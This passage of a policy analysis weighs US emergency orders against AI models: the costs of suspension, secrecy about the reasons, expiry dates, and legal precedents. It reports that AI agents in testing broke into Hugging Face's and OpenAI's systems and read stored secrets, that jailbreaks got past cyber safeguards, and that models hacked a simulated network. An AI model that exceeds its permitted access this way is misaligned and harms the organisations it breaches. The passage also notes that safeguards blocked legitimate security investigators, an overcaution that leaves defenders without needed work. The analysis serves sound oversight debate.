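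The government might have been able to prevent a second breach on 19 July, when agents broke into part of OpenAI's own cloud systems and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation, and mentioned it when the companies compared findings on 20 July. If Hugging Face had found that name a few days earlier and shown it to investigators, they might have traced the attack to OpenAI before OpenAI did. An order on 17 or 18 July to stop all such tests would then probably have prevented the breach.

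By 20 July OpenAI was already shutting the tests down, so an order could only have sped up the shutdown. The company locked away the research model and related models on 23 July, stopped all work on the model on 25 July, and found and shut down one more version on 29 July. OpenAI took ten days from the first alert to find every copy, even though it was willing to act and was working on its own computers.

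The wording of an order would also have mattered. An order like Lutnick's in June, which restricted who could use a released model, would not have applied to a research model that no customer could use. Suspending the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol would have cut off paying users while the tests continued. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) makes a similar point about the government's voluntary checks, which take place before release and would not stop a model still in testing.

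OpenAI estimates in hindsight that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. No official had even a day's warning. The incident is therefore better evidence for a duty to report warning signs quickly than for a power to act in secret. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta both said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing.

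### The speed and cost of a deliberate attack

July's incident was an accident, and a deliberate attacker might be quicker. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted way in. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, those two OpenAI models broke into the network in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, although it had played a part in the Hugging Face intrusion, so a model that fails this test may still be able to break into a real company.

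*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At the median pace, one attacker could break into ten networks like the one in the test in a week, one after another, for about $1,700.

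These figures should be discounted somewhat because AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, a setup mistake gave the models extra access at the start, and no defenders were fighting back. The results describe what an attacker could do to a company that isn't watching its network, after getting past the model's safeguards or stealing the model.

Even so, they make it hard to defend requiring officials to win a week-long court case before suspending a model. In June, Anthropic took its models offline within five hours of receiving Lutnick's letter, slightly less time than the fastest Zero Energy run took. A week's wait could mean many more victims. But a hearing a week after the suspension gives attackers no extra time, because the model stays offline until the judge rules. The evidence on speed therefore supports acting before a hearing, which the middle view already allows, but not skipping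 the hearing.

### What an order cannot reach

An order against a provider works only while attackers need that provider. Frank Teruel of the security firm Arkose Labs told Axios in July that leading laboratories can filter requests for dangerous abilities. The open-weight models that trail them by a few months lack this protection, he said, and nobody can add it to copies that people already have.

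How long an order can hold attackers back therefore depends on how far open-weight models lag behind the best models. In 2025 AISI found that they trailed by six to ten months in hacking ability. It has since found a narrower gap, which The Decoder puts at about four months. AISI warns that the narrower gap does not show whether open-weight models will match the large jump that the best hosted models made in April 2026, so the lag could be longer for the most dangerous abilities.

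If downloadable models catch up in four months, an order issued on the day a model comes out protects people for roughly four months. After that, attackers can download a model about as capable, while the restricted model's legitimate users are still locked out. Because the order loses value with time, there is a case for an expiry date even if officials were right to issue it.

An order is less effective against stolen weights, because once thieves have a copy, suspending the original stops only lawful users. Foreign providers are also beyond the reach of a US order, although the US government could forbid American cloud companies to run their models. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that some people in the technology industry think controls would only hamper US firms, because powerful Chinese models are free to download. This is a good objection to an order aimed at an ability that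 free models already have, as Anthropic said was the case with the June jailbreak. As an objection to all controls, it goes too far while the best American models can do things that no free model can.

### What a mistaken shutdown costs

Most of the people who lost access to Fable in June could probably use another chatbot for a few days without much trouble. A company like Legion, which had built its product on Fable, would have had to either wait or adapt its software to another model and retest it. Each extra day probably costs such a company more than the last, as more customers leave for good.

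An order that shuts down a model also takes it away from security teams that use it against attackers. Hugging Face's experience in July shows what the security leaders who signed the June open letter stood to lose. Its staff wanted to use leading hosted models to analyse the attack, but the models' safeguards blocked their requests because they could not distinguish an investigator's request from an attacker's. The staff instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model they could run on their own computers, and did in hours what would usually take days. An order shutting down the hosted models would also have left the staff unable to use them.

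Hugging Face had the skill and hardware to run a substitute, but a hospital or a small water company may not. In a letter to OpenAI published by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026), the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the House cybersecurity subcommittee worried that attackers can overcome a model's safeguards and that the same safeguards can keep defenders from using it.

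Open-weight models thus make an order less useful, but also less harmful to well-equipped defenders. An exemption could reduce the harm to other defenders. Covino and colleagues want a federal strategy for giving agencies, contractors and operators of critical infrastructure access to the most capable models for defence. If Lutnick had exempted his approved organisations on the first day of the June order, rather than two weeks later, their security teams would have kept access to Mythos. But officials would have had to trust every organisation on the list.

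### A worked example

A simple rule can weigh these costs against the danger. An order is worth its cost while

p × H > C

where p is the chance that the threat is real, H is the harm the order would avert each day if it is real, and C is what the order costs each day.

In this invented example, a tester reports that a jailbreak lets users attack company networks. Officials estimate a 40% chance that the threat is real (p), harm of $40 million a day if it is (H), and a cost of $10 million a day from suspending the model (C). On day 2, p × H is $16 million, which is more than C, so suspending the model is the right decision even though the threat is more likely false than real.

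Engineers then try to reproduce the attack, and finish on day 6. If the threat is real, their test has an 80% chance of succeeding. If it is not, the test still has a 10% chance of appearing to succeed. Out of 100 alarms like this one, 40 would be real, and the test would succeed for 32 of them and fail for 8. The other 60 would be false, and the test would appear to succeed for 6 of them and fail for 54. So the threat would be real in 8 of the 62 cases where the test fails, or about 13%, and in 32 of the 38 cases where it appears to succeed, or about 84%.

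| | p | p × H per day | C per day | Better decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 2, before the test | 40% | $16 million | $10 million | Keep the order |
| Day 18, if the test failed | 13% | $5.2 million | $10 million | Lift the order |
| Day 18, if the test succeeded | 84% | $33.7 million | $10 million | Keep the order |

A judge reviewing the order on day 2 would have the same evidence as the officials and no good reason to disagree with them about the danger, but could still find that no statute allowed the order. By day 7 the judge would also have the test result. If the test had failed and the officials had planned to keep the order in place until day 18, the length of the June order, lifting it on day 7 would avoid 11 days of net costs at about $4.8 million a day, or $53 million in all. A ruling after day 18 would save none of that money and could only settle what officials may do next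 time.

Court review adds nothing if officials would have lifted the order as soon as the test failed, and it does harm if the judge lifts orders that should stay. Across the 100 alarms, lifting the 62 orders with failed tests would save $300 million a day, while lifting the 38 with successful tests would lose $900 million a day. A court would therefore do more good than harm only if it were more than three times as likely to lift an order after a failed test as after a successful one. A judge who read the test report would probably meet that threshold, provided the government had to hand it over, but one who ignored the evidence would not, which is Posner and Vermeule's worry.

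The answer also depends heavily on H. If the jailbreak could help someone black out a city and H were $1 billion a day, the order would be worth keeping at any p above 1%, and a failed test would be far from enough to justify lifting it. If officials could choose any figure for H, they could defend almost any order, so a court would need evidence for H as well. If attackers could do three-quarters of the same damage with a model they had already downloaded, H would fall to $10 million a day, and the shutdown would not be worth its cost even on day 2.

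A filter can make a shutdown no longer worth its cost, even without new evidence about the threat. Suppose engineers finish a filter on day 18 that prevents 90% of the harm and costs users $1 million a day in wrongly blocked requests. Keeping the whole model offline would then prevent at most another $4 million of harm a day, at an extra cost of $9 million a day. Officials should replace the shutdown with the filter, even if they are certain that the threat is real.

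## Can the reasons be published without revealing the danger?

A judge can read a test report in a closed courtroom, so a government could defend an order without publishing anything. But customers, rival developers and most members of Congress would not know why a model had been withdrawn or whether another might be. Defenders of confidentiality reply that attackers would also learn anything the government published. The strength of that reply depends on which part of its reasons the government publishes.

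### Five things an order could disclose

| What the government discloses | What it would have been in June 2026 | What an adversary would gain |
|---|---|---|
| That an order exists | Two Anthropic models need an export licence | Very little, since every user could see that the models had gone |
| The statute | ECRA and one export regulation | Nothing, since both are public |
| The legal test | An "unacceptable risk" of military-intelligence use | Nothing from a test already in a public regulation |
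| The finding | A jailbreak gets past the safeguards against cyberattacks | A reason to probe this model and similar ones |
| The technical evidence | The prompts, the planted flaws and the test results | A method to copy |

The existence of an order is more sensitive when nobody outside the company can use the model. If officials halted work on a research model because it had learned to design a dangerous virus, spies would learn from an announcement which company's servers to break into. A legal test can also be sensitive if it includes a secret threshold, since a developer who knew the threshold could train a model to score just below it.

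The finding is the hardest part to classify, because an official can word it broadly or narrowly. Attackers would learn almost nothing useful from a broad finding that a model can help with cyberattacks, but they would learn most of the method from a narrow finding that it will write attack code when asked for repairs. Once a provider has switched off a hosted model, the remaining danger is that attackers will use the jailbreak on other models with the same weakness. Security researchers handle a similar problem by telling a program's maker about a flaw before publishing it. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for such flaws, normally gives the maker 90 days. A government could publish the statute and the test on the first day, warn other developers privately, and publish a fuller finding once they had fixed their models.

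In June the government kept very little secret by not describing the jailbreak, because Anthropic outlined the technique that evening. Officials may have had better reasons for not saying which foreign spies they feared.

### A framework that some companies have seen

President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409; White House, 2026), classifies the process for identifying "covered frontier models" but imposes no secrecy on the voluntary framework for reviewing those models before release. The order gives nobody a right to enforce it in court.

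Officials finished the framework by their 1 August deadline but shared it only with a few companies. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they went through it on 4 August with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms. People briefed on the meetings then described it to reporters. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*, it excludes open models and covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks, but doesn't clearly define either criterion. During the government's 30-day review, the developer would limit its own employees' access to the model, keep it in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it.

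Officials could black out a detailed list of those security measures, since a thief might learn something from it. The definition of a covered model seems unlikely to help an attacker, but a small developer needs it to find out whether the government expects to see its next release.

The administration has said little about why it is withholding the framework. An unnamed White House official told reporters on 3 August that the fact that materials are unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The nonprofit Protect Democracy (2026) quotes the remark in a lawsuit over the framework. The official presented withholding it as a choice and did not describe any danger in publishing it. Forlini could not establish whether officials were worried about national security, wanted to avoid comments from outside experts, or had some other reason.

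By then the government had reportedly also stopped publishing its own tests. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that in June officials told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the executive order. This came amid concern that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. A White House spokeswoman did not address the pause, saying only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. The center was expected to keep testing models and working with other agencies.

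Yet the center's earlier reports show that officials can safely publish a finding about a jailbreak, at least in an easy case. In September 2025 the center reported that a common jailbreak got the most secure model from DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, to comply with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. Attackers already knew the technique, so they learned little from the percentages. A similar comparison of Fable with GPT-5.5 would have largely answered the House members who asked Lutnick whether other public models could do the same.

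### The lawsuit over the framework

Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government records. It sued them on 1 September. It wants the text, the terms for companies taking part, the names of the "trusted partners" who get early access, and the scheme's legal authority. It is not asking for the classified benchmarks or thresholds. Its lawyers argue that the information loses its value within weeks because officials apply the framework to each new model. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) lists a request for a preliminary injunction among the papers filed on the first day.

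The complaint also argues more broadly that "[c]ourts cannot review action they cannot identify". A company left off the government's list of trusted partners may never learn that it was considered, let alone why it was rejected.

On 30 October the government withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, and said it could not separate out any part of them for release, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). One is a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July, which the government withheld under three exemptions. Exemption 1 protects properly classified material, Exemption 3 protects material that another statute keeps secret, and Exemption 5 protects internal deliberations and legal advice. The court has apparently not yet ruled on whether the exemptions apply.

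The claim that the framework is classified is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. But officials may have classified some or all of it since then. The classification rules have long allowed this under certain conditions, even after someone requests a record. Exemption 5 is also doubtful, because the Supreme Court held in *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975) that agencies cannot use it to hide their "working law", meaning the rules they actually apply. The government could answer that a voluntary framework is not law, and that argument is stronger the more freely companies can refuse to take part.

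In a freedom-of-information case, the government normally has to give the other side a list describing each record it withholds. Here the list disclosed the framework's title, date and length, even though the government withheld the framework itself. The list also included a draft executive order from May that discussed legal authority. Officials have good reason to keep their lawyers' advice private, but they could name the statute they settled on without disclosing that advice.

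Critics on the left and right largely agree that the framework should not be secret. More than two dozen organisations, including the conservative group Americans for Prosperity and the consumer group Public Citizen, asked the White House in September to publish it, according to Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*. They argued that secrecy could entrench the largest laboratories while leaving developers of open models uninformed. The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, adds that outsiders cannot tell whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. This matters to allies such as the UK, whose testers lost access in June.

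Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* proposes a compromise based on a distinction in Trump's order. Officials would keep the tests classified but publish a rough threshold, based on computing power or capability, so that developers would know whether to expect a review. Some developers might build models just below the threshold. Officials could reduce that problem by moving the threshold from time to time and keeping the right to review a model below it for stated reasons.

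### What a court allowed the government to hide about phone shutdowns

The best legal precedent for secrecy concerns mobile networks. After the London bombings of July 2005, US officials cut mobile service in four New York tunnels in case someone used a phone to set off a bomb. They had not warned the phone companies or the public, and the confusion led the federal government to adopt Standard Operating Procedure 303, a protocol for shutting down mobile networks, in 2006. When state or federal security officials request a shutdown, a federal coordination centre asks them a series of questions to check that the shutdown is necessary, then notifies the phone companies. A presidential advisory committee published this outline, but the protocol's full text and the questions stayed secret.

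EPIC, a privacy group, requested both from the Department of Homeland Security in 2012, a year after San Francisco's transit agency cut mobile service in some stations to disrupt a protest. A trial judge ordered the department to release them, but the federal appeals court in Washington reversed that decision in *EPIC v. DHS* (2015).

The main issue was an exemption for law-enforcement records whose release could "endanger the life or physical safety of any individual". The trial judge had thought the department must identify the people in danger with some precision. The appeals judges disagreed because "any individual" covers whoever happens to be near a bomb, and nobody can name those people in advance. They also accepted the department's argument that someone who learned the verification steps could impersonate an official and interfere with a shutdown, leaving a bomber able to use a phone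 as a detonator. They sent the case back for the trial judge to consider whether the department could release any part of the document.

Some of this reasoning carries over to AI. A provider needs a way to check that an order really comes from the government, or a fraudster could forge one and take a model away from millions of people. Publishing the contact names and codes used for that check would be foolish.

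But EPIC had asked for operating instructions, so the court did not decide whether officials could hide a particular shutdown or the law behind it. The court was also interpreting an exemption that Congress wrote and can change. India's Supreme Court, by contrast, requires officials to publish internet-shutdown orders.

The ruling does raise a problem for anyone drafting an AI statute. If danger to unnamed people is enough to justify withholding information, an official could say that almost any fact about a model's hacking abilities endangers someone, such as a patient in a hospital that attackers might target. If publication were left to freedom-of-information law, the public would probably learn very little. A statute would have to state which parts of an order the government must publish, even if an exemption would otherwise apply.

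### How the surveillance court publishes its rulings

The United States already has a similar duty for secrets at least as sensitive as a jailbreak. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court decides whether the government may conduct wiretaps and other surveillance in national-security cases, usually after hearing only the government's side. Under the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015, the director of national intelligence must review every ruling that contains a significant interpretation of law and publish as much of it as practicable, with sensitive passages blacked out. If even a redacted version would be too dangerous, the director can withhold it, but the attorney general must then publish an unclassified summary of the legal interpretation.

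In May 2023, for example, the government published a ruling showing that the FBI had repeatedly broken the rules for searching a database of intercepted communications. In one case an analyst searched for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The government evidently concluded that it could disclose such mistakes without revealing whom it was watching or how.

The method has two weaknesses. The officials who redact a ruling work for the branch of government it may embarrass, so they have a motive to black out too much. They are also slow. The court issued that ruling in April 2022 and the public saw it 13 months later, whereas the June order on Fable and Mythos lasted 18 days.

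Much of the delay is avoidable for an AI order. Judges mix facts and law over dozens of pages, so reviewers have to separate them line by line. An official writing a new order could put the statute, the test and a broadly worded finding on a public first page and the evidence in a secret annex. A judge could see the annex under the courts' rules for closed evidence and decide later whether to release any of it.

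### When there is no order to publish

Officials can often get what they want by asking. On 26 June, the day Lutnick partly restored Mythos, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations. OpenAI limited access under pressure from the administration, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). Saif Khan, a former technology adviser to the Biden administration quoted by PYMNTS, complained of an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" for approving models.

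The practice seems to go well beyond one release. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and likens the NSA's part in these reviews to "a secret regulatory regime". VandeHei broadly approves, calling the government's handling of the encryption problem "smart, proactive thinking".

That problem concerns cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and passwords secret. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on it. The NSA then asked all three to pause the work, and they did, according to sources cited in *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Geo News. One source said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October. Google's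 research nearly stopped in November.

The government told the public about the danger before the public learned of the NSA's request. On 2 December the NSA and two other agencies announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting "the security of some cryptography currently in use", and that these posed no immediate and widespread threat. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA also told operators of the most sensitive government networks which unapproved encryption methods to remove. On 3 December the New York Times reported that the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic had been made at the NSA's request.

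Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement on 5 December that each had found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). They said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or exact timelines. They did not mention a pause or a request from the NSA, but they agreed with the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

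The government and the companies thus published a finding about a danger far more serious than June's jailbreak while withholding the technical evidence. This strongly suggests that officials can separate a finding from the evidence behind it. It also shows that a vague finding can cause confusion and alarm. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts had to explain that there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption. The price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply.

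Keeping the pause itself secret may have been useful for a while. If it had become known, foreign laboratories would have learned that this line of research was promising and that their American rivals had stopped. VandeHei says the talks stayed secret for months, which gave the companies and the government time to plan a move to newer encryption. But by 2 December the government had itself announced that the research was producing results, which removed most of the reason for hiding the pause.

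The pause also has drawbacks that nobody can weigh in public. One of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic had lost nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates hold for cryptography, the pause has used up about two-thirds of the lead. The NSA is now considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work and give the agency a first look at significant findings. Some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own research. Reuters could not determine whether the rules would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thinks the government is right to make such decisions. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that nobody can "maintain a monopoly over math", and expects the effort to fail because foreign companies will do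 the work anyway.

A researcher who wanted to challenge the pause would have trouble finding an agency action that a court could review. Under the APA, courts generally review an agency's action only if it is final and has legal consequences, and a request that a company may lawfully refuse usually has none. The researcher would probably have to argue that the request was really a threat.

*National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) is the main Supreme Court authority for that argument. Maria Vullo ran New York's financial regulator. The NRA, a gun-rights group, alleged that in 2018 she had told executives at the insurance market Lloyd's that she would be lenient about unrelated violations if they stopped doing business with gun groups. The justices ruled unanimously that the NRA could pursue its claim, assuming the allegations were true because the case was at an early stage. An official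 may try to persuade a company, but may not coerce it to punish or suppress someone else's speech. To distinguish persuasion from coercion, the Court considered the official's wording and tone, her power over the company, whether the company took her words as a threat, and whether she mentioned consequences.

The NSA's request could fall on either side of that line. The agency does not license AI companies, and nobody has reported an explicit threat. But the companies had seen what happened to Anthropic in June and had since heard Kessler's warning about ignoring the voluntary process, so even a polite request could have sounded like a threat. However, a company that agrees with a request has not been coerced, and Altman has said publicly that the decision belongs to the government.

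Other obstacles would remain even if the researcher could prove a threat. Vullo had allegedly targeted a group for its views, whereas the NSA is worried about what attackers could do with a piece of mathematics. Publishing research is speech, but a court might treat running experiments on a private model as conduct. The researcher would also have to show that the NSA caused the loss. A month after *Vullo*, in *Murthy v. Missouri*, the Court threw out a lawsuit over government pressure on social media companies because the plaintiffs could not show that officials, rather than the companies' own policies, had caused the removal of their posts. That link is harder to prove when laboratories issue a statement presenting restrictions as their own decision. Damages are uncertain too, since an appeals court ruled in 2025 that Vullo was immune from paying them. Such immunity does not stop a court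 from ordering an official to end the pressure.

Congress could make these requests easier to examine by requiring officials to put them in writing and send a copy to the congressional intelligence committees. The official would have to name the legal power that would apply if the company refused, or state that there was none, so that the company would know whether it could say no. The government would publish the request once secrecy no longer served a purpose, which for the cryptography pause could have been 2 December.

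## Do emergency powers end? Evidence on time limits

Publishing the reasons for an emergency order lets people argue against it, but the order stays in force until someone lifts it. An order with an expiry date ends unless an official renews it, so the date's effect depends on how easy renewal is. The United States has half a century of experience with time limits on emergency powers.

### A yearly limit that the president can renew alone

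In the early 1970s, four states of emergency were still in force in the United States. One dated from the bank closures of 1933, according to Little on the History Channel's website. After a Senate committee drew attention to them, Congress passed the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which ended all four and set rules for new ones.

To declare an emergency under the act, the president issues a proclamation, sends it to Congress and publishes it. The president must also name the statutes that officials will use, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026). The emergency ends after a year unless the president publishes a notice continuing it. The act requires each house of Congress to meet every six months to consider a vote on ending the emergency.

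The president's emergency powers come from statutes other than the act, and presidents use IEEPA most often. To use it, the president must also find an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad. The president can then block or prohibit many kinds of transactions in which a foreign country or person has an interest. For example, a president could declare that foreign hackers' use of American AI models was such a threat and forbid companies from serving foreign customers. The ban could last as long as the emergency, which the president could extend each year with a short notice.

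The president might not need a new declaration to issue an emergency order on AI models. President Obama declared an emergency over foreign cyberattacks in 2015, and President Trump renewed it in March 2026. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump has since revoked, among the orders that amended the 2015 declaration.

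### How Congress lost its majority vote

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 originally let Congress end an emergency by a simple majority in each house, and the president could not veto the result. The Supreme Court ruled out that arrangement in an immigration case, *INS v. Chadha* (1983). An immigration judge had let Jagdish Chadha stay in the country after his student visa ran out, and the House of Representatives voted to overrule that decision. The Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a law, so both houses must approve the measure and the president must have a chance to veto it. Congress amended the act in 1985 to meet this requirement.

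A president who wants to keep an emergency can veto a resolution ending it, and Congress needs two-thirds of both houses to override the veto. In 2019 majorities in both houses voted twice to end Trump's declared emergency at the Mexican border. He vetoed both resolutions, and Congress failed to override either veto.

The six-monthly review has been no more effective. Congress ignored it for decades, and in *Beacon Products v. Reagan* (1987) a federal appeals court held that a missed review does not end an emergency. The act also sets deadlines, in calendar days, for voting on a resolution to end an emergency after a member introduces it. In March 2025 the House avoided these deadlines by adopting a rule that no day in the rest of that year's session would count as a calendar day for resolutions against Trump's emergencies over Canada, Mexico and China.

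### How long emergencies last

The Brennan Center lists 91 emergencies that presidents had declared under the act by June 2026. Of these, 47 were clearly still in force, with a median age of just over 11 years. Another six, declared in 2024 and 2025, have no recorded renewal or end. Including them would lower the median to about seven and a half years.

The oldest US national emergency still in effect concerns Iran. President Carter declared it in November 1979, ten days after militants seized the US embassy in Tehran. Iran released the last hostages in January 1981, but President Trump renewed the emergency in November 2025, 46 years after it began.

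A long emergency can be justified. Many of the 47 support sanctions on governments that are still hostile, such as North Korea's. But Congress has had years to put those sanctions into ordinary law, and it has had no reason to while presidents renew the emergencies each year. Congress has ended only one emergency on the list, the one over COVID-19, through a resolution that President Biden signed in April 2023.

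The yearly limit ends emergencies that presidents no longer want. Obama's swine flu emergency, for instance, seems to have expired after a year because nobody renewed it. But a missed deadline may not matter much. The Brennan Center notes that a 1995 emergency over Iranian oil "technically lapsed" for two months in 2018 because of a mistimed renewal. Presidents have continued it ever since.

Presidents are also declaring emergencies more often. They averaged about seven per four-year term from 1981 until Trump's second term began, according to a New York Times analysis carried by The Spokesman-Review. The Brennan Center lists 11 in the first year or so of that term.

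### What the tariff ruling means for AI models

Trump used IEEPA to impose tariffs in response to two of the threats behind those declarations, drug trafficking and trade deficits. IEEPA lets the president "regulate" imports, but on 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that this power does not include taxing them (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers*, 2026).

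The vote was six to three. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, and that a power to regulate does not necessarily include a power to tax, according to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs*. Only Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined his further argument that Congress must clearly grant a power of such economic importance before a president can claim it. The other three justices in the majority thought the ordinary meaning of the statute was enough to decide the case.

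The Supreme Court ruled only on what the statute allows, so it did not have to decide whether trade deficits were really an emergency. *A Legal Analysis of the Supreme Court's Tariff Ruling* (Padfield, 2026) quotes the majority as claiming "no special competence in matters of economics or foreign affairs". In a case about an AI order, what the statute allows is also the part a judge can review without seeing any secret evidence.

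The ruling would not by itself defeat an IEEPA order that stopped a company from serving foreigners, because such an order is not a tax and IEEPA expressly lets the president "prevent or prohibit" transactions. A fee on foreign use of American models would be much more vulnerable because it would resemble a tariff. An order that also cut off American users would have a different weakness, since IEEPA covers only transactions with a foreign interest. A company could also invoke the exemption for informational materials, which has already come up in lawsuits over app bans.

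The tariff case shows that courts can be slow to end an emergency measure. One trial judge ruled against the tariffs in May 2025, but that ruling was on hold during the appeal, and the government had collected over $130 billion by the time the Supreme Court decided. Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* records that Trump replaced the tariffs within hours of the decision, using section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974. Tariffs under that section last at most 150 days unless Congress extends them, so the decision moved him from an open-ended power to a limited one. But the emergency over trade deficits remained in effect, and he renewed it a month later.

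### The 90-day orders on power plants

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary require power plants to run in an emergency. It is a closer model for AI orders because an official uses it to direct particular companies and each order has its own time limit. An order that may conflict with environmental rules can last no more than 90 days, but the secretary can renew it for as long as the department considers necessary, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act*.

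The limit causes little trouble when the emergency is a storm. In January 2026, for example, Energy Secretary Chris Wright issued a series of orders during a winter storm, mostly at the request of grid operators and utilities. The Department of Energy's *2026 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026) shows that the Texas orders ended within four days and that the last order in the series ended by mid-February.

In May 2025 Wright began using the same power to keep old plants from closing. He issued the first order for the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan, eight days before its owner planned to shut it. He has issued seven 90-day orders in a row for Campbell, and the latest runs until 12 February 2027, when the plant will have operated under emergency orders for almost 21 months. He has issued similar orders for plants in Pennsylvania, Washington, Indiana, Colorado and Florida. By mid-November 2026, a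 new order had followed every order of this kind that had ended during the year.

The department has evidence of a problem. Its extensions for Campbell cited grid alerts on at least 40 of 69 days in the summer of 2025 and a forecast that the region would be 1.4 gigawatts short of capacity in 2027, according to POWER's *DOE Has Issued More Than 40 Section 202(c) Emergency Orders*. But grid planners can prepare for a shortage forecast for 2027, and the department told the court that an emergency does not have to be imminent. Environmental groups say there is no evidence that Campbell has ever prevented a blackout, and they put the cost of keeping it open at more than $600,000 a day, according to Daly (2026), *Defying court order, Energy Department again forces Michigan coal plant to stay*. The plant's owner says it has spent more than $300 million.

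Each order expired before its opponents could get a ruling on it. They had to ask the department to reconsider each order before they could sue over it. By August 2026, Michigan's attorney general had filed five requests for reconsideration and four court petitions, according to *AG Nessel to Challenge 6th Unlawful DOE Order Forcing Operation* (Michigan Department of Attorney General, 2026). The department published its answer to objections to the second Campbell order on 21 January 2026, two months after that order had ended. The other lawsuits were on hold while the court considered the first one (Jones Day, *DOE Orders on Availability of Coal-Fired Power Plants Challenged in Court*, 2026).

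The federal appeals court in Washington ruled on 11 September 2026, nearly 16 months after the first order and more than a year after it expired. Both sides had asked the judges to decide the case anyway, under the mootness exception for short, recurring disputes, according to *D.C. Circuit Review—Reviewed* in the Yale Journal on Regulation. All three judges found that the department had exceeded its authority. They wrote that its reading of "emergency" "invites frequent federal interventions that are unsupported by the statute" (quoted in Howland (2026), *Court rejects DOE ‘emergency’ order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep*).

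Wright renewed the order for the Washington state plant the same day. He renewed three more orders later that month, and Campbell's in November. The department disagrees with the ruling and has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Daly describes the November renewal as defying the court. But the judges had formally set aside only the first order, which had already expired. Their reasoning does seem to cover the rest.

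An AI company could face the same sequence. Suppose a statute let the commerce secretary order a model offline for 30 days and renew the order each time it expired. The company would sue over the first order, and the secretary would replace that order before the judge ruled. After a year, the company might win its case against the first order, which had expired 11 months earlier, while the twelfth order still kept its model offline.

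### The Patriot Act's expiry dates

Congress can also put an expiry date on the power itself. The USA PATRIOT Act, the surveillance law it passed six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, set 16 provisions to expire at the end of 2005. Congress later made 14 of them permanent and gave the other two new expiry dates. It also added some safeguards, including a way for businesses to challenge demands for their records.

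One of the two temporary provisions, section 215, let the FBI obtain business records with an order from the surveillance court. Congress extended it repeatedly, including a four-year extension in 2011 that made no changes. Most Americans did not know that the government was using section 215 to collect phone records in bulk. Senator Ron Wyden, who knew but could not reveal the details, warned during the 2011 debate that the public would be angry to learn how officials interpreted the law.

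Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked the programme's existence in 2013. Section 215 next came up for renewal in June 2015. It lapsed briefly before Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended the bulk collection. Section 215 lapsed again in March 2020 because the two houses could not agree on terms, although investigators could still use it in cases they had already opened.

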